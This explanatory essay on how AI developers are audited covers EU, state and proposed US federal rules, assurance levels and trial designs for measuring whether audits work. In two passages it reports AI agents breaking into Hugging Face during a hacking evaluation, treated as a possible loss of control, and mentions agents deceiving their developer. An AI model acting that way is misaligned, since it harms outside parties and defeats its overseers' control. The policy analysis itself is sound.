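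The EU AI Act's main check happens before a high-risk system goes on sale, so it is more like the approval of a new car model than a yearly test. The developer of a hiring tool can usually do this check itself, but an independent body does it for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, and the European Commission can also run its own evaluations. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so their effects can't be measured yet. According to the law firm Cooley, Vietnam is stricter about independence and requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

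### Audits of a developer's own promises

Neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to have their compliance audited, according to Cooley. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite opposition from several trade groups, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

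Under the engrossed bill (the version its first chamber passed), a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must follow the framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

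The audit does not test whether the promised precautions are good enough. Suppose one developer promises to run 10,000 safety tests before each release and runs 9,000, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs 100. The auditor would report a deviation by the first developer and might find nothing wrong with the second. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that several developers' frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for their views. A developer can also weaken a promise before the next audit, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

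Such an audit can still catch a company that ignores its own rules under pressure. For example, OpenAI's staff let the hacking evaluation continue after the alarm that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could have checked whether the company's procedures required them to stop it. The audit would have revealed a dangerous lapse if they did, but might have found full compliance otherwise.

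The trade groups argued that Illinois was acting too early because there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this a weak argument, since the audits do not start until 2028 and the law will create demand for auditors. This is a fair answer about the supply of auditors, but it is less convincing about standards, which depend on solving the measurement problems described in the previous section. Matt Schruers, who heads one of the trade groups, argues that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggests starting from the work of existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

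Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still decides whom to hire the following year. In Gujarat, factories got lenient reports from auditors they chose and paid. Developers have another reason to prefer a lenient auditor, according to Cooley, because regulators and people suing the company may use the audit report as evidence. Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and have not settled how to deal with this conflict of interest, state representative Doug Fiefia said at the debate Keith reported.

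### An outside standard in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would keep a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and add a separate assessment for the largest developers. The assessor would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer follows its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

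The developer cannot write this standard for itself, but the standard may be impossible to apply precisely. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, but not if the chance is 20%, which makes it $200 billion. The assessor would have to tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

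The bill gives assessors some reason to be careful. They would lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to correct it. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct. Assessors would also have to report within seven days if a new capability or a change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

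The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse access, do not respond to an assessment or break promises in their own frameworks. It includes no fine for leaving safeguards inadequate after the assessor has recommended a correction. The government could suspend the model, but only if it found that catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier.

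The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass soon. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and in September LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan outlined a rewrite on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026).

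The rewrite would also preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. The rewrite's full text had not appeared by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. None of the three speakers at the debate Keith covered was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

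### Voluntary audits

In its original form, California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would get some legal protection if a certified model injured someone. Another Californian bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public have a way to report misconduct by them.

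A voluntary scheme like the one in SB 813 would be as hard to evaluate as Alabama's voluntary car inspections, because careful developers would probably be the first to apply.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, so a company that fails its audit could damage its reputation but would not face a fine.

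Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator on site every day could see how staff respond to an alarm, which a yearly auditor has to reconstruct from records. But the evaluator may become reluctant to criticise people who have become colleagues.

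### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a safe model can still cause harm if thieves steal its weights or managers ignore warnings. The audits would cover risks from deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This scope is much broader than that of the Illinois law, which focuses on catastrophes.

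The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would each require still less trust, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but consider the two higher levels not yet feasible.

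Suppose a developer claims to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. In a basic audit, the auditor might read the company's report on those tests. In a more thorough one, the auditor might also examine the original records, interview the staff who ran the tests and repeat some of them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that the company had no secret models, perhaps by accounting for all of its computing power.

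The levels describe how reliable an audit's conclusions are, not how much harm the audit prevents. If the safety standard is poor, even an AAL-4 audit may only establish beyond doubt that a company complies with it. A higher level also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find a flaw in the model. Researchers could test how well auditors find flaws by planting some, as in the experiments described in the previous section.

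Many objections to this proposal concern the auditors, who are few and whose quality may fall if their number grows quickly. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a developer. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

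Developers may also object that giving outsiders deep access makes secrets more likely to leak. To limit this risk, the proposal would let only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. This protects the company, but it means the public has to trust conclusions it cannot check.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could benefit from a larger market for audits, including Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the claim that audits would improve safety is a prediction based largely on other industries. The Gujarat experiments showed that audits in other industries can be nearly worthless or quite effective, depending on their design. The paper also recommends funding independent analysis of the quantity and quality of audits. This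 would be useful, but a study of harm would have to measure outcomes for the people the audits are meant to protect.

### Too few developers for a trial

If regulators audited half of the frontier developers and compared them with the rest, they still could not learn whether audits prevent catastrophes. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that audits halve this risk. Researchers would need about 63 catastrophes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used earlier for crashes. The five unaudited developers would cause one catastrophe every 20 years on average, so the trial would take more than 1,200 years.

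Studying a more common kind of harm would not entirely solve the problem, because there would still be very few developers. If regulators chose three of six developers to audit by lottery, there would be 20 possible groups. Even if the three audited developers turned out to be the safest, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Counting the opposite result, in which they are the three least safe, raises the probability to one in ten, which does not meet the usual 5% standard. The audited and unaudited groups would also affect each other, since developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff.

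A period without catastrophes would not show that audits work. If ten developers went five years without one, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of 3 ÷ 50 developer-years, or 6% a year for each developer. At that rate, there would be nearly an even chance each year that at least one of the ten caused a catastrophe.

There are too few AI developers for a trial that randomises developers, but a trial could randomise their releases. Suppose five developers each release a model about every nine weeks, or about 30 releases a year. A lottery could assign half of the models to a more thorough audit before release. After release, a separate team that did not know which audit each model had received would spend a fixed time looking for serious flaws in each one. If the team found an average of four flaws in models given the ordinary audit, one year of releases would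 be enough to detect a reduction of about half, and four years would be enough to detect a reduction of about a quarter. A real study would need to be larger, because successive models from one developer share some of their flaws. It would measure flaws, an intermediate outcome, because catastrophes would still be too rare to compare between the two groups.

### Lotteries among companies that use AI

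Ordinary trials are more practical for companies that use AI than for those that develop it, because thousands of companies use it and the harms from its use are more common. New York City could require employers to register their hiring software, then choose half of them by lottery for an official check of their audits. Without the register, researchers would again be unable to tell employers who were avoiding the law from those it did not cover. Researchers would also have to compare all the employers in the two halves, including those that ignored the check, since employers who cooperate may discriminate least.

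Researchers often measure hiring discrimination by sending employers made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. If about a quarter of applications get a reply, researchers would need more than 200,000 to detect the effect of a law that halved this gap, which would be expensive but possible.

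Testing the software directly would take far fewer applications. Researchers could run the same application through a hiring tool twice, once with each name, so only the name could explain a difference in score. However, they would need access to the tool, and they would not learn how managers use its scores. A manager might treat two applicants differently even if the tool treated them equally.

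### Staggered starting dates

Lawmakers who do not want to exempt anyone from audits permanently could use a lottery to decide who starts first. For example, a third of the hospitals that use AI to read X-rays might begin audits in 2028, another third in 2029 and the rest in 2030. During the first two years, researchers could compare missed diagnoses at hospitals that had started with those at hospitals still waiting.

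If many of the hospitals buy the same software, though, its developer may fix a fault for all of them as soon as the first audit finds it. The hospitals still waiting for an audit would benefit too, so the comparison would underestimate the audits' effect. The lottery should therefore assign starting dates to software products instead of hospitals. But if 600 hospitals use only 12 products, the study has 12 independent cases, which may be too few. Hospitals that expect an audit in 2030 may also start preparing in 2028, and this deterrence would also make the comparison underestimate the audits' effect.

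Existing laws take effect on different dates, but lawmakers did not assign those dates at random. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to hiring tools eight months before they apply to medical devices, and the two carry such different risks that comparing them would reveal little about the rules' effects. In Illinois, a company that grows past $500 million in revenue after 2028 must hire an auditor within 90 days. This staggers the starting dates by company size, but it will only ever affect a handful of companies.

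### Incident reports and how much people use AI

Researchers could also track reported incidents before and after audits begin, but they need to know how much people use the system. Suppose a chatbot's developer reports 40 harmful incidents in the year before its first audit and 60 in the year after, while conversations increase from 10 million to 30 million. The 50% rise in incidents would make the audit appear to have made things worse, but the rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per million conversations.

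The federal FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident would also give researchers many more cases to study than the engrossed Illinois bill's. The Illinois bill counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody is injured or killed, and the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in might still count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but under the Illinois bill it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

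From 2029, the Illinois bill would have the state publish a yearly report on these incidents that combines the companies' figures and omits their names. To relate incidents to audits, researchers would need at least each developer's figures and the number of people using its models. Codes could replace the developers' names, although with so few developers, readers might easily guess which was which.

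Audits may also raise the number of incidents that developers record, as OSHA's inspections raised the number of injuries that employers logged. The Californian researchers avoided this problem by using insurance claims instead of the logs. AI has no comparable source yet, partly because it is often unclear whether an insurance policy covers harm caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle that question to encourage companies to have audits. Settling it could also eventually give researchers a count of harm that does not depend on what developers choose to report.
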